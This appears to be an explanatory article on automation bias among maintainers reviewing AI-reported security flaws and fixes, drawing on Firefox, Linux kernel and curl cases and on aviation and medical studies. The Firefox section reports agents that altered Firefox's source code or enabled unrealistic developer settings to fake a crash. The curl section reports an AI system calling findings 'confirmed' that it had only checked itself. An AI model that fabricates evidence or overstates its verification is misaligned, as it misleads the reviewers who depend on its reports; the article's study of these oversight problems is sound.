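# Automation bias and the review of security fixes for flaws reported by AI systems

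## From an AI report to an installed fix

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It now matters in software security because AI systems report large numbers of flaws in widely used programs, often with a proposed fix. The person who decides what to do with each report is usually a maintainer, someone with authority over what enters a software project's official code. A maintainer can study the flaw and the proposed fix, or can trust both because the system has been right before.

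Whether the reported flaw is real, whether the fix is right, and whether anyone examined either are separate questions. A real flaw can get a bad fix, a fix that nobody read can be good, and a careful reader can approve a bad one.

### A table with too many rows

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers meant to prevent, such as running the outsider's own code. The mistake can be very small. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's account of flaws it found in the Firefox browser with the help of AI models, includes one such example, bug 2026305, which concerns tables on web pages.

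A table cell can span several rows, and the page's author sets how many with a number called the "rowspan". The HTML standard limits this number to at most 65,534, and zero means that the cell covers all the remaining rows in its group. Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, quote this rule in their bug tracker.

Firefox stores this part of a table's layout in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers up to 2^16 − 1, or 65,535. If a page specifies a larger span, the browser clamps it to the permitted maximum. A span of zero passes the clamp, but the true span then depends on the number of rows, and with more than 65,535 rows it no longer fits in the field. A program that stores too large a number in such a field typically keeps only the last 16 bits, so 65,536 becomes 0 and 65,540 becomes 4. Other code then processes an enormous table using the wrong count. Mistakes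 of this type can cause the program to read or write memory that belongs to something else, and an attacker who can control where that happens can use this to break in.

Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge quantities of semi-random input to see what breaks, had missed the bug for years. Presumably they rarely generated a page with both a zero span and 65,536 rows.

An AI report is a description of a suspected flaw that comes wholly or mainly from an AI system. The report of the table bug included a proof of concept, which is an input or program that triggers the flaw. Mozilla describes this one as extremely small. A developer can use it to see the fault happen in the browser, without having to follow an argument about bits. That helps a good deal with triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious before anyone starts on a fix.

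The fix, or patch, is the change to the code that should remove the flaw. For an overflow like this one, a developer could clamp the computed span as well as the requested one, widen the field, or add a check where the wrong count causes damage. A wider field may use more memory for every table cell, and a check in one place doesn't protect other code that reads the same count. A clumsy change could also introduce a new fault, called a regression, such as spoiling the layout of a legitimate page. Yet any of these changes might stop the proof of concept from working, so that test is much better evidence that the flaw is real than that the fix is right.

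A flaw reported by an AI system does not necessarily get an AI-written fix, either. A person may write the patch, and the two cases raise different worries about who understood the flaw and the fix.

In a review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the project accepts it. Mozilla's *rowspan values are capped at 8190*, an older public record about the same number, shows the process from end to end. In September 2011 a user, Steve Bowman, reported that Firefox scrambled his company's very long tables after row 8,190, and he attached a page that showed the fault. Another participant confirmed it. Boris Zbarsky, a developer, traced the limit to the 13-bit field for the number of rows a cell spans. The field for columns also had 13 bits, although browsers capped column spans at 1,000, which needs only ten. He proposed moving three bits from the column field to the row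 field, and asked a colleague, Bernd, what he thought. Others measured how long the page took to load. One participant was unsure whether allowing larger tables would leave the browser as well protected against pages that try to hang it.

Zbarsky then wrote the patch and Bernd approved it. The project merged the patch, accepting it into its official code, and someone tried a test build and found that Bowman's page now came out right. The fix still had to go out in a release, the packaged version that ordinary users install. That release was Firefox 9, planned for 20 December 2011.

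Adding three bits to thirteen gives sixteen, so the field that Zbarsky enlarged is probably the one that overflowed in 2026. Nobody in the comments raised the case of a zero span. This was a helpful discussion among people who knew the code well, and it fairly represents ordinary human review, including what such review can miss.

The fix for the 2026 bug reached users on 7 April 2026, in Firefox 149.0.2. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-5731* (2026), a copy of the relevant entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists the table bug among 28 that share a single number. Mozilla, which writes the software, is upstream, and those who build on it or install it are downstream. They include Debian and Red Hat, which package Firefox for their versions of the Linux operating system. GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, links the entry to 24 Red Hat advisories. Debian's *CVE-2026-5731* lists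 the packages in the security archives of three Debian releases as fixed, but the older packages in the main archives of the same releases as vulnerable. A machine that gets no packages from the security archive can therefore keep the flaw long after Mozilla has removed it.

### Four claims to check or to accept

Between an AI system's report of a flaw and an installed fix, people judge four claims: that the flaw exists, that it is as serious as stated, that the fix is correct, and that the released update should be installed. Different people judge each claim, using different information.

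Whoever does triage decides whether the flaw exists. In a small project this is a maintainer, and in a large one it is a security team. They can run the proof of concept, read the code in question and search for earlier reports of the same flaw. Running the proof of concept is quick, but the result can need careful interpretation. For certain Firefox flaws, Mozilla lets the AI model alter the browser's source code while it builds its proof of concept, provided the altered code runs only inside the sandbox, the walled-off process that handles web content. The premise is that an attacker has already taken over that process by other means. The rule is reasonable, but it means that a crash proves something only if the alteration kept to it, so somebody has to check the alteration.

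Upstream maintainers and security teams rate the severity of a reported flaw, and downstream administrators use the ratings to decide what to install first. To check that a flaw is as serious as the report states, the upstream teams could ask for a working attack. Mozilla generally does not build one. It rates a bug as high from predictable symptoms, such as a report from a memory-checking tool that the program wrote outside its bounds, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Of the 271 bugs that Mozilla credited to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview in Firefox 150, it rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

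Severity ratings for the same fix can disagree. In its advisory for Firefox 149.0.2, Mozilla (2026) rated the bundle that contains the table bug high. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the same bundle "critical", at 9.8 out of 10, in the record that GCVE reproduces, and noted no known exploitation. That score assumes that an attack needs no action by the user, which seems inconsistent with a flaw that someone has to open a web page to trigger. On its page for an older, long-support version of Firefox, Mozilla (2026) listed the overall impact as low but again rated the same entry high. An administrator who sorts updates by the first label they see is relying on one source's judgment, and the choice of source can change an update's priority.

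The reviewer and the maintainer who merges the change decide whether **the fix is right**. They have the most to look at: the change itself, the code around it, the project's automated tests, the behaviour of the proof of concept before and after, and other places where the same mistake might recur. They can also approve the change without looking at any of this. An unread fix is one that a person accepts or installs without examining the code change. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a fix was read, because approval usually leaves only a mark. In the 2011 case the mark was "review+", and the conversation around it suggests that people had thought about the change.

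Users, administrators and downstream packagers decide whether to install the update, often by having left automatic updates switched on. Most of them have little information on which to base that decision. In its advisory for the bundle with the table bug, Mozilla said only in general terms that memory-safety bugs were present and that an attacker might have been able to exploit some of them. It mentioned neither tables nor AI. Mozilla ordinarily keeps the detailed reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. It does sometimes disclose AI's role. In the advisory for Firefox 150, Mozilla (2026) credited three entries to researchers "using Claude from Anthropic". Users could in principle read the changed source code, but hardly anyone does, and some commercial services are designed to spare customers that work. Under Lightwell, an IBM and Red Hat scheme described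 by Infosecurity Magazine, Red Hat writes, builds and signs the fix, and the customer deploys it without repeating the validation.

### Bias, error and justified reliance

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of error. One, the commission error, is acting on a machine's wrong advice. A maintainer makes this error by merging a patch for a nonexistent flaw because the report sounded expert. A reviewer makes it by approving an AI-written fix that limits the wrong value, and an administrator makes it by interrupting a hospital's systems for an emergency update because of an inflated severity score.

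An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Such errors are harder to notice because nothing happens at the time. For example, an AI report might name one place where a row count overflows, and the developer might repair it without looking for others. If a project runs an AI scanner over every incoming change, as Mozilla intends to do, a reviewer might assume that a change is safe because the scanner flagged nothing. A low severity rating can also lead to an omission error by leaving a dangerous report at the bottom of the queue.

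Relying on a machine can still be reasonable. Suppose a maintainer has checked two hundred reports from one tool and found nearly all of them sound. Accepting the next one unchecked during a busy week may well be a good decision, even if that report turns out to be false. Conversely, someone who approves whatever the tool produces can be biased even if nothing goes wrong for months. Trust is justified when it depends on how reliable the tool is and how much harm an error would do. A maintainer with this kind of trust would check more if the tool's record got worse, or if the code protected passwords instead of drawing table borders.

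An excellent record of finding real flaws is not enough reason to trust a tool's fixes, and it is even less reason to trust its severity ratings. A maintainer who has watched the proof of concept crash the program hardly relies on the tool to know that the flaw is real, but may rely on it completely for the patch.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the first half of 2026, AI reports to several important projects went from mostly worthless to mostly real, and their number rose steeply. The time maintainers had for them did not grow to match.

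The file-transfer tool curl is the best-known case. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 because of a flood of low-quality AI-generated submissions. Some months later, Elektroniktidningen reported him saying that the worthless reports had stopped and that the project was getting more and more good ones, almost all written with AI help. Ending the rewards could explain some of this, since it removed a motive for sending junk. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, and the same shift at other projects lends his view some support. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed with him. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users access to models with stronger security skills.

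The published numbers are large. The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, told the magazine in August that reports and enquiries to its security inbox had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Outsiders reported only 41 of the bugs behind the April fixes, but people still had to write and review every fix. Mozilla describes long days even though it could draw on more than 100 people for the code.

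Junk reports have not disappeared everywhere. In May 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub was still receiving so many empty submissions that it began to require a working proof of concept with each one, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. The same month, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that people with the same tools kept finding the same bugs, so even a correct report could waste the reader's time.

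A maintainer who expects junk has good reason to doubt each report. Once most reports are true, believing them is usually right and saves volunteers scarce time, but the occasional false report or bad patch becomes easier to miss. Maintainers may also have less time for a second look. Projects have traditionally kept a reported flaw secret until a fix was ready. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-distribution program HAProxy, told colleagues that he and others were giving up such embargoes for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day.

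## Why people accept a machine's answer unchecked

Unlike a vague complaint about a crash, an AI report with a patch attached gives the maintainer a file name, a line number, an account of how a count overflows, and perhaps four lines of new code. Psychologists call a message like this a cue. Without it, the maintainer would have to search for an explanation by reading the function, working out which values can reach it, and checking what else uses the count. Because the cue supplies an answer before this search begins, the maintainer can easily accept the answer instead of searching.

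Checking the answer takes effort and usually finds nothing wrong. If a proper check of a patch takes 40 minutes and 95 in 100 of the tool's patches are right, a maintainer spends about 13 hours on checks for every bad patch found, even if the checks never miss one. If 99 in 100 are right, that rises to about 67 hours. Few people do this calculation, but they notice that last month's checks found nothing, and they make the next one shorter. The shorter checks seem to do no harm, because most patches are fine anyway and a bad one may cause no visible trouble for months.

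The effort needed to correct an answer also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

### Attention and past success

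Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought these observations together in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Complacency here means watching an automated system less closely than one should, as when an operator stops checking a pressure gauge because the controller has always kept the pressure steady. Research on automation bias concerned people who take advice from a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention.

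On their account, people become complacent when they have several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They attend to whatever seems to need it, and a system that works well doesn't seem to. Reliability therefore matters as much as workload. If a system is consistently right, people check the underlying evidence less often, and they continue to do so as long as nothing bad results. An obvious failure can make them check more often again for a while. Experts were also susceptible, and practice alone did not eliminate the problem.

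If this is correct, people check the most dependable tools least, so a rare error by a good tool is more likely to get through than any one error by a poor tool. Competing tasks are also common in software projects, where a volunteer with forty reports in the queue has reason not to spend an afternoon on the first.

### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. They gave 80 students a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. A gauge that a student missed returned to normal after ten seconds. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told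 them what to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, gives the results. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed the wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, about 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

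On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So they believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they had a perfect source of information in front of them, but they still mostly followed the aid. The students who made the most errors of this kind tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

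A writer in Aviation Today (2000) thought these results should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid helped them on the 88 events where it worked properly.

The students may have followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauge, or because they looked and believed the aid anyway. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. In each of 18 versions, she told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and they chose which engine to shut down. She scored following the computer as +1 and following the gauges as −1, so a group with no preference would average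 zero. The average was 0.01, and the students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, the average was −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably acted before checking the gauge, without weighing it against the aid. This seems plausible, although answering a questionnaire at leisure is not much like steering with a joystick. The near-zero average in the aircraft scenario also concealed two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

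### Radiologists with wrong ratings

A radiologist who doubts a machine's rating of a mammogram can check it only by reading the image, which takes skill. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how far wrong ratings would mislead people who had that skill (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Their 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the supposed system a good record. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

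| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. Experience did more to limit the size of certain errors. When the supposed AI system rated an image as more suspicious than it was, the beginners followed it further than either of the other groups did.

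When the ratings were correct, all three groups scored about the same. A hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference between its newest and its best radiologists. Something similar could happen in a software project where most AI-written fixes are good, because everyday results would show little of a reviewer's skill at catching the bad ones.

The experiment has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured reactions to a simulated system, not one in clinical use. The system's error rate was also high, at 12 wrong ratings in 40, and a real product that was wrong so often might soon lose its users' trust.

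These results are also harder to explain by a failure to look, because everyone had the mammogram in front of them. An eye-tracking study partly explains them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. A machine's answer can therefore make people examine the evidence less thoroughly even when they have it open. This is also a concern for code review, where a reviewer can scroll through a whole patch in ten seconds.

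### Separating bias from ordinary error

The beginners in Dratsch's study scored 60 percentage points lower when the AI's ratings were wrong than when they were right. This gap does not measure automation bias, because the beginners might have made some of the same mistakes without AI. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with the same radiologists' performance without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 12 mammograms with wrong ratings might also have been harder to read than the rest.

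Measuring automation bias properly requires reviewers' error rates with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. The rates with and without advice have to come from the same cases. An example with invented numbers shows why. Many reviewers judge 100 security patches, and half of the reviewers also see a tool's verdict on each patch. The tool judges 90 patches correctly but passes the other ten, which are faulty.

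| Reviewers | Error rate on the 90 patches the tool gets right | Error rate on the 10 it gets wrong | Errors per 100 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 40% | 22 |
| With the tool | 5% | 70% | 11.5 |

Reviewers with the tool wrongly approve 70% of the ten faulty patches, and reviewers without it approve 40%. The 30-point difference is the effect of the wrong advice, and the other 40 points are ordinary error.

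Looking only at the reviewers who have the tool also overstates the effect of wrong advice. Their error rate is 70% with wrong advice and 5% with right advice, but wrong advice accounts for only 30 points of that 65-point difference. Another 15 come from right advice, which cut errors on the other patches from 20% to 5%, and the remaining 20 arise because the ten patches with wrong advice were harder to begin with. All three may contribute to the 60-point gap among Dratsch's beginners, but nobody can work out the proportions from the published scores.

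The tool in this example causes substantial bias but still cuts total errors by nearly half. If the error rates stayed the same, it would reduce total errors as long as it was right about more than two thirds of the patches. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly rejecting a good patch is usually much less harmful than shipping a security hole.

Skitka's experiment compared students with and without an aid. For missed events, the rates were 41% with the aid and 3% without it. She considered the same comparison impossible for wrong instructions, since students without an aid have none to follow. But her totals allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the unaided students' correct responses on other events from their overall score leaves about six, which suggests that they responded correctly to practically all six events for which the aid gave wrong instructions. Almost all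 of the 65% rate of following wrong instructions would then be due to the aid.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed the research on computer systems that advise clinicians. Most studies found that these systems improved performance overall. When the advice was wrong, though, the risk of a commission error was 26% higher than with no advice. This increase is relative, so it would raise the invented reviewers' 40% error rate to about 50%, not 66%. The effect is much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch's results might suggest, and it comes from only four studies.

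Researchers can also find out what people would have done alone by asking them first. *Confirmation bias* (2025) had people answer a two-choice question and state their confidence before they could discuss it with GPT-3.5, an early language model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI system's estimate. They moved to the AI system's side of an important threshold, 25%, in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times.

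Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The figure doesn't show how persuasive a wrong estimate was, because the total includes cases in which the AI system was right or agreed with the expert. Still, more than half of the changes were for the worse. Under time pressure, such changes were no more frequent, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

Asking experts for their own estimate before showing them the AI's may reduce the effect that researchers want to measure. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit code, cites evidence that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its answer. The 7% might therefore have been higher if the experts had seen the AI estimate from the start.

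None of these measurements can show that following the machine was unreasonable, since someone who cannot check a very reliable tool may do best to follow it. Skitka's students had less excuse for following the machine, because they could have checked it at a glance.

### When checking is hard

Medical evidence suggests that automation bias can occur even when people are doing a single task, although many automation researchers thought it occurred only when people did several at once. Three of the four studies behind Goddard's 26% involved a single task. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera proposed that the difficulty of verifying the machine's answer might matter more than the number of tasks. Verification in the simulator means looking at one gauge, but in diagnosis a doctor may have to gather several findings and fit them together to know whether the advice makes sense. People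 can run short of attention on that task alone.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, while missing and false alerts led to omission and commission errors. Neither harder cases nor interruptions changed the size of the effect. Perhaps this is because an alert can be easy to verify even in a complicated case. A patient may take ten drugs, for example, but a prescriber may need to look up only one interaction to judge the warning.

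Explanations from the machine do not reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they increased it, and other research in which they reduced it when verifying the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A proof of concept meets that condition, but a paragraph of reasoning about a patch may be persuasive without being any easier to verify than the patch itself, and a reader who finishes it may feel they have checked the patch.

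### Advice from language models

Flight aids gave short instructions, and the supposed AI system in Dratsch's experiment gave a category on a scale. A language model can write several pages defending a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that such fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, the clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding with the system, even when they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong answer. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

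This result makes it harder to rely on professionals to notice when they need to check. People usually take a second look when they feel doubt, and the AI system apparently weakened that doubt without removing the reason for it. *Trusting the Tool* cites a similar finding about office work, in which people with fluent AI help felt that they understood the material well but learned the least.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Diagnosis is closer to code review than a student's button-pressing is, because in both diagnosis and review, a trained person has to decide whether an explanation fits the evidence. But the doctor is usually explaining symptoms, whereas the reviewer has to predict what a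 change will do.

### Rejecting good advice

People also sometimes ignore machines that are right. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner may take out the battery. Maintainers who spent 2025 reading worthless AI reports had a similar experience, and a few may now be closing reports of real flaws.

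*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets. It defined automation bias as following incorrect advice and "algorithm aversion" as rejecting correct advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Algorithm aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups.

The cadets' training or experience may have made them less credulous, but it did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice. A course that teaches maintainers only suspicion might reduce the number of bad patches that get in but leave more real flaws open, and it would look successful if judged only by the number of bad patches.

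The same caution applies to this result as to the experiments on over-reliance. Someone who rejects correct advice may dislike algorithms, or may be so confident in a wrong answer that they would have rejected a colleague's advice too. The balance between rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice also depends on how often the machine is right, because people have more chances to reject correct advice when more of the advice is correct.

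### From gauges to code

We can learn little about maintainers from the specific error rates in the flight simulator. The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while using a joystick, and they had an infallible source of information on the screen. A maintainer can usually leave a patch until the next day but has no gauge that shows whether it is correct. Even a maintainer who checks carefully can approve a bad patch, so ordinary error probably accounts for a larger share of bad approvals than of the mistakes in the simulator. Experiments in which programmers read code are better evidence of the size of that share.

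The findings on missed events apply better to some security tools than to others. Skitka's aid was supposed to announce every event, so students came to rely on its silence as a sign that nothing had happened. The same goes for a scanner like the one Mozilla plans to run over every change. A single AI report doesn't imply that the rest of the file is free of flaws, but it may still draw a reader's attention away from the other lines, much as a wrong rating drew radiologists' attention away from a cancer.

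Motivation differs too. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and many later experiments used people recruited online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent where domain experts did tasks that matched their real work. This is somewhat reassuring, because maintainers know their code and care about it. But Dratsch's radiologists showed bias even though they were experts at a familiar task, and the studies in the survey differed in many other ways.

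Software maintainers get less feedback on their decisions than participants in most laboratory experiments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 386 people received advice from an assistant built on the language model GPT-5. The assistant argued for the right answer in either all or half of the opening rounds. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, so they could adjust their trust. A maintainer who merges a patch isn't told whether it was the right decision. If the patch is bad, a stranger may report it a year later, after the maintainer has accepted several hundred more.

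## How large projects handle AI-reported flaws

The best-known projects say people still check AI-reported flaws and read the fixes, but their methods differ. Mozilla's engineers normally see a report from Mozilla's own system only after that system has made Firefox crash. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, want a named person to take responsibility for every change, whatever tool wrote it. At curl, a small security team reviews the findings by hand.

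### Firefox

Mozilla tried having older models read its code for flaws, but too many of the reports were false for it to use the method widely. Its present system runs a model inside a harness, software that gives the model tools and a task, then tests its output. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer at Mozilla, described the system's steps in an interview reported in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026).

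First, a model scores source files on how likely they are to contain a memory error and how easily a web page can reach the code. An agent, a model that works through many steps by itself, then gets one file and is in effect told that the file contains a bug. It writes a web page meant to trigger the bug, opens the page in a copy of Firefox with a built-in memory-checking tool, and tries again if nothing crashes. It succeeded on the fourteenth attempt for one flaw in the code that handles captions on groups of form fields.

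An agent with this instruction sometimes produces false evidence. Grinstead described agents that altered Firefox's source code to create a flaw, or switched on unrealistic settings meant only for developers. Mozilla therefore runs a second agent to look for such shortcuts before an engineer sees the report. Machines first check whether the flaw is real, and the engineer then receives a web page that crashes the browser.

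Grinstead told TechRadar that the process leaves "almost no false positives". This is believable, since an engineer can open the page and watch the crash. But it covers only the flaws the harness can demonstrate. The harness would have much more trouble proving a flaw that let one website read another's data without a crash, and engineers might never hear of it.

Grinstead said in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic's Mythos has rewritten Firefox's approach to cybersecurity* that for every bug in Mozilla's account of the spring's work, one engineer wrote the patch and another reviewed it. The team asked an AI system for a patch each time but usually could not use the code directly, so the engineer used it as a template. "We have not found it to be automatable," he said.

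His June interview with Vo describes how an agent proposes a patch and the harness rebuilds Firefox with it and reopens the crashing page. The patch then goes through Mozilla's ordinary review. In one case the draft was correct but incomplete, and an experienced engineer who recognised the same problem in several related places replaced it with a broader change. Retesting the original page could not have shown that the draft was too narrow. The engineer had to know the surrounding code, and evidently did more than glance at the patch.

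In November, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) wrote in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla uses language models "to identify and fix" security bugs. They don't say who writes or reviews the fixes. They may mean only drafts like these, or engineers may now be merging more AI-written code than they did in the spring. Grinstead's statement about two engineers was about the spring's bugs and may no longer describe what Mozilla does.

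Having two engineers on each fix also doesn't show how carefully the second one checked it. April's fixes averaged about four per code contributor, which sounds manageable. But by late November, the Firefox team was putting 27% of its engineering effort into security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report based on foreign coverage.

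That share had nearly tripled, but April had about 17 times as many fixes as a typical month in 2025. The two comparisons use different months, so they don't give a reliable figure for time per fix. But if the number of fixes stayed anywhere near April's, engineers now spend much less time on each one than they used to. Ready-made test pages and draft patches could explain the drop, as could quicker reviews.

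Mozilla usually rates severity without building an attack, partly because a failed attempt might lead engineers to dismiss a dangerous bug. A single bug rated high is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the attacker still has to get through other layers of protection. The ratings therefore tend to be too high rather than too low. This matters little to Mozilla, which also fixes bugs rated moderate or low, but it may matter more to an administrator who has to decide whether an update justifies interrupting people's work.

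### The Linux kernel

Changes to the Linux kernel go by email to the maintainers of the various parts of the code, without all passing through a single system like Mozilla's harness first. The project relies heavily on the "Signed-off-by" line, which anyone submitting a change adds with their name to certify that the change is a legitimate contribution.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, tried an AI system in early 2026. It gave him 60 findings with fixes, and about a third were wrong. He said even the wrong ones pointed to a real problem, so he had more reason to trust the tool's reports of flaws than its fixes. In August he said at least a third of the results from such tools were wrong or harmful.

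Checking patches is well worth the effort when about one in three is bad. If each check takes 40 minutes, a reviewer finds a bad patch about every two hours, compared with every 13 hours when the tool is right 95% of the time.

The Linux kernel's rules now forbid AI systems from signing off on changes. The person who submits AI-written code has to review it, sign off on it and take responsibility for it, and should name the tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

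These rules followed an argument in 2025. In a conference talk that June, kernel developer Sasha Levin discussed a patch he had generated with a language model. Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that this surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

The maintainer may well have read every line of the patch, and Corbet's account does not suggest otherwise. It also does not suggest that the patch was a security fix. But maintainers often decide how closely to read a change partly by who sent it, and Levin was an established developer. Anyone who relied on his reputation would have thought they were relying on his skill at writing kernel code, when they were relying on his skill at checking code written by a model. He may be very good at both, but the maintainer had no chance to consider the difference.

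Developers then disagreed about what to disclose and where. David Alan Gilbert proposed a "Generated-by" line for any tool that creates a patch, including older tools unrelated to AI. Levin wanted to use the existing line for co-authors. Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review, and that a permanent record would be free advertising for the tools. Kees Cook at first opposed a line in the patch itself but later saw a use for it, since developers might one day need to find every patch from a particular tool. If a tool repeatedly made the same subtle mistake, such a record would help people find the other cases, including those the original reviewers had missed.

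David Hildenbrand expected to meet contributors who could not explain their own patches and would simply pass his questions to the tool that wrote them. Review depends a good deal on such questions. In the 2011 discussion of Firefox's tables, Boris Zbarsky could explain why one field had bits to spare because he had looked into it himself. A reviewer who gets a model's fluent answer through an intermediary may learn nothing about whether anyone understands the code. Al Viro, another kernel developer, wanted somebody behind every patch who could handle active questioning. Steve Rostedt suggested that signing off should also mean that the submitter understands the change and can fix problems with it.

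A signature can't guarantee that the submitter understands the patch. Viro pointed out that people have long submitted machine-generated patches they didn't understand, and they signed those too. The disclosure rule also depends on honesty. Mark Brown expected some submitters to use AI tools without saying so, whatever the project decided, and Cook considered a ban unenforceable. The rules do make it clear who is to blame for a bad patch, which gives the submitter a reason to read it first but may also make the maintainer feel safer reading it less closely.

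### curl and OpenSSL

Daniel Stenberg signed up for access to Claude Mythos on behalf of curl but never received it. Instead, someone who had access scanned curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results in May 2026. He described what followed in his blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

The results listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. According to the accompanying notes, the AI system had confirmed them by inspecting the source code again. Stenberg found the word amusing because only the AI system had confirmed anything. He and his colleagues on the security team then spent several hours reviewing the list. Three were false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The team judged the fourth to be an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity.

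A crash would not have been enough to identify the three false positives. Suppose a function misbehaves when a programmer passes it an overlong name, and the manual tells programmers not to do that. A test could show the misbehaviour, but someone would still have to decide whether the curl project had promised to prevent it. Mozilla avoids much of this problem by focusing on memory errors that a web page can cause, which are rarely acceptable in a browser.

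The same results also described about twenty other bugs that the system did not consider security flaws. Stenberg reported barely any false positives among them, and the team was fixing the ones it agreed with. The system was therefore good at finding bugs but poor at identifying which were security flaws. A maintainer who trusted its five security findings would have announced four vulnerabilities that did not exist. However, five findings are a tiny sample, and curl has been searched for flaws unusually thoroughly.

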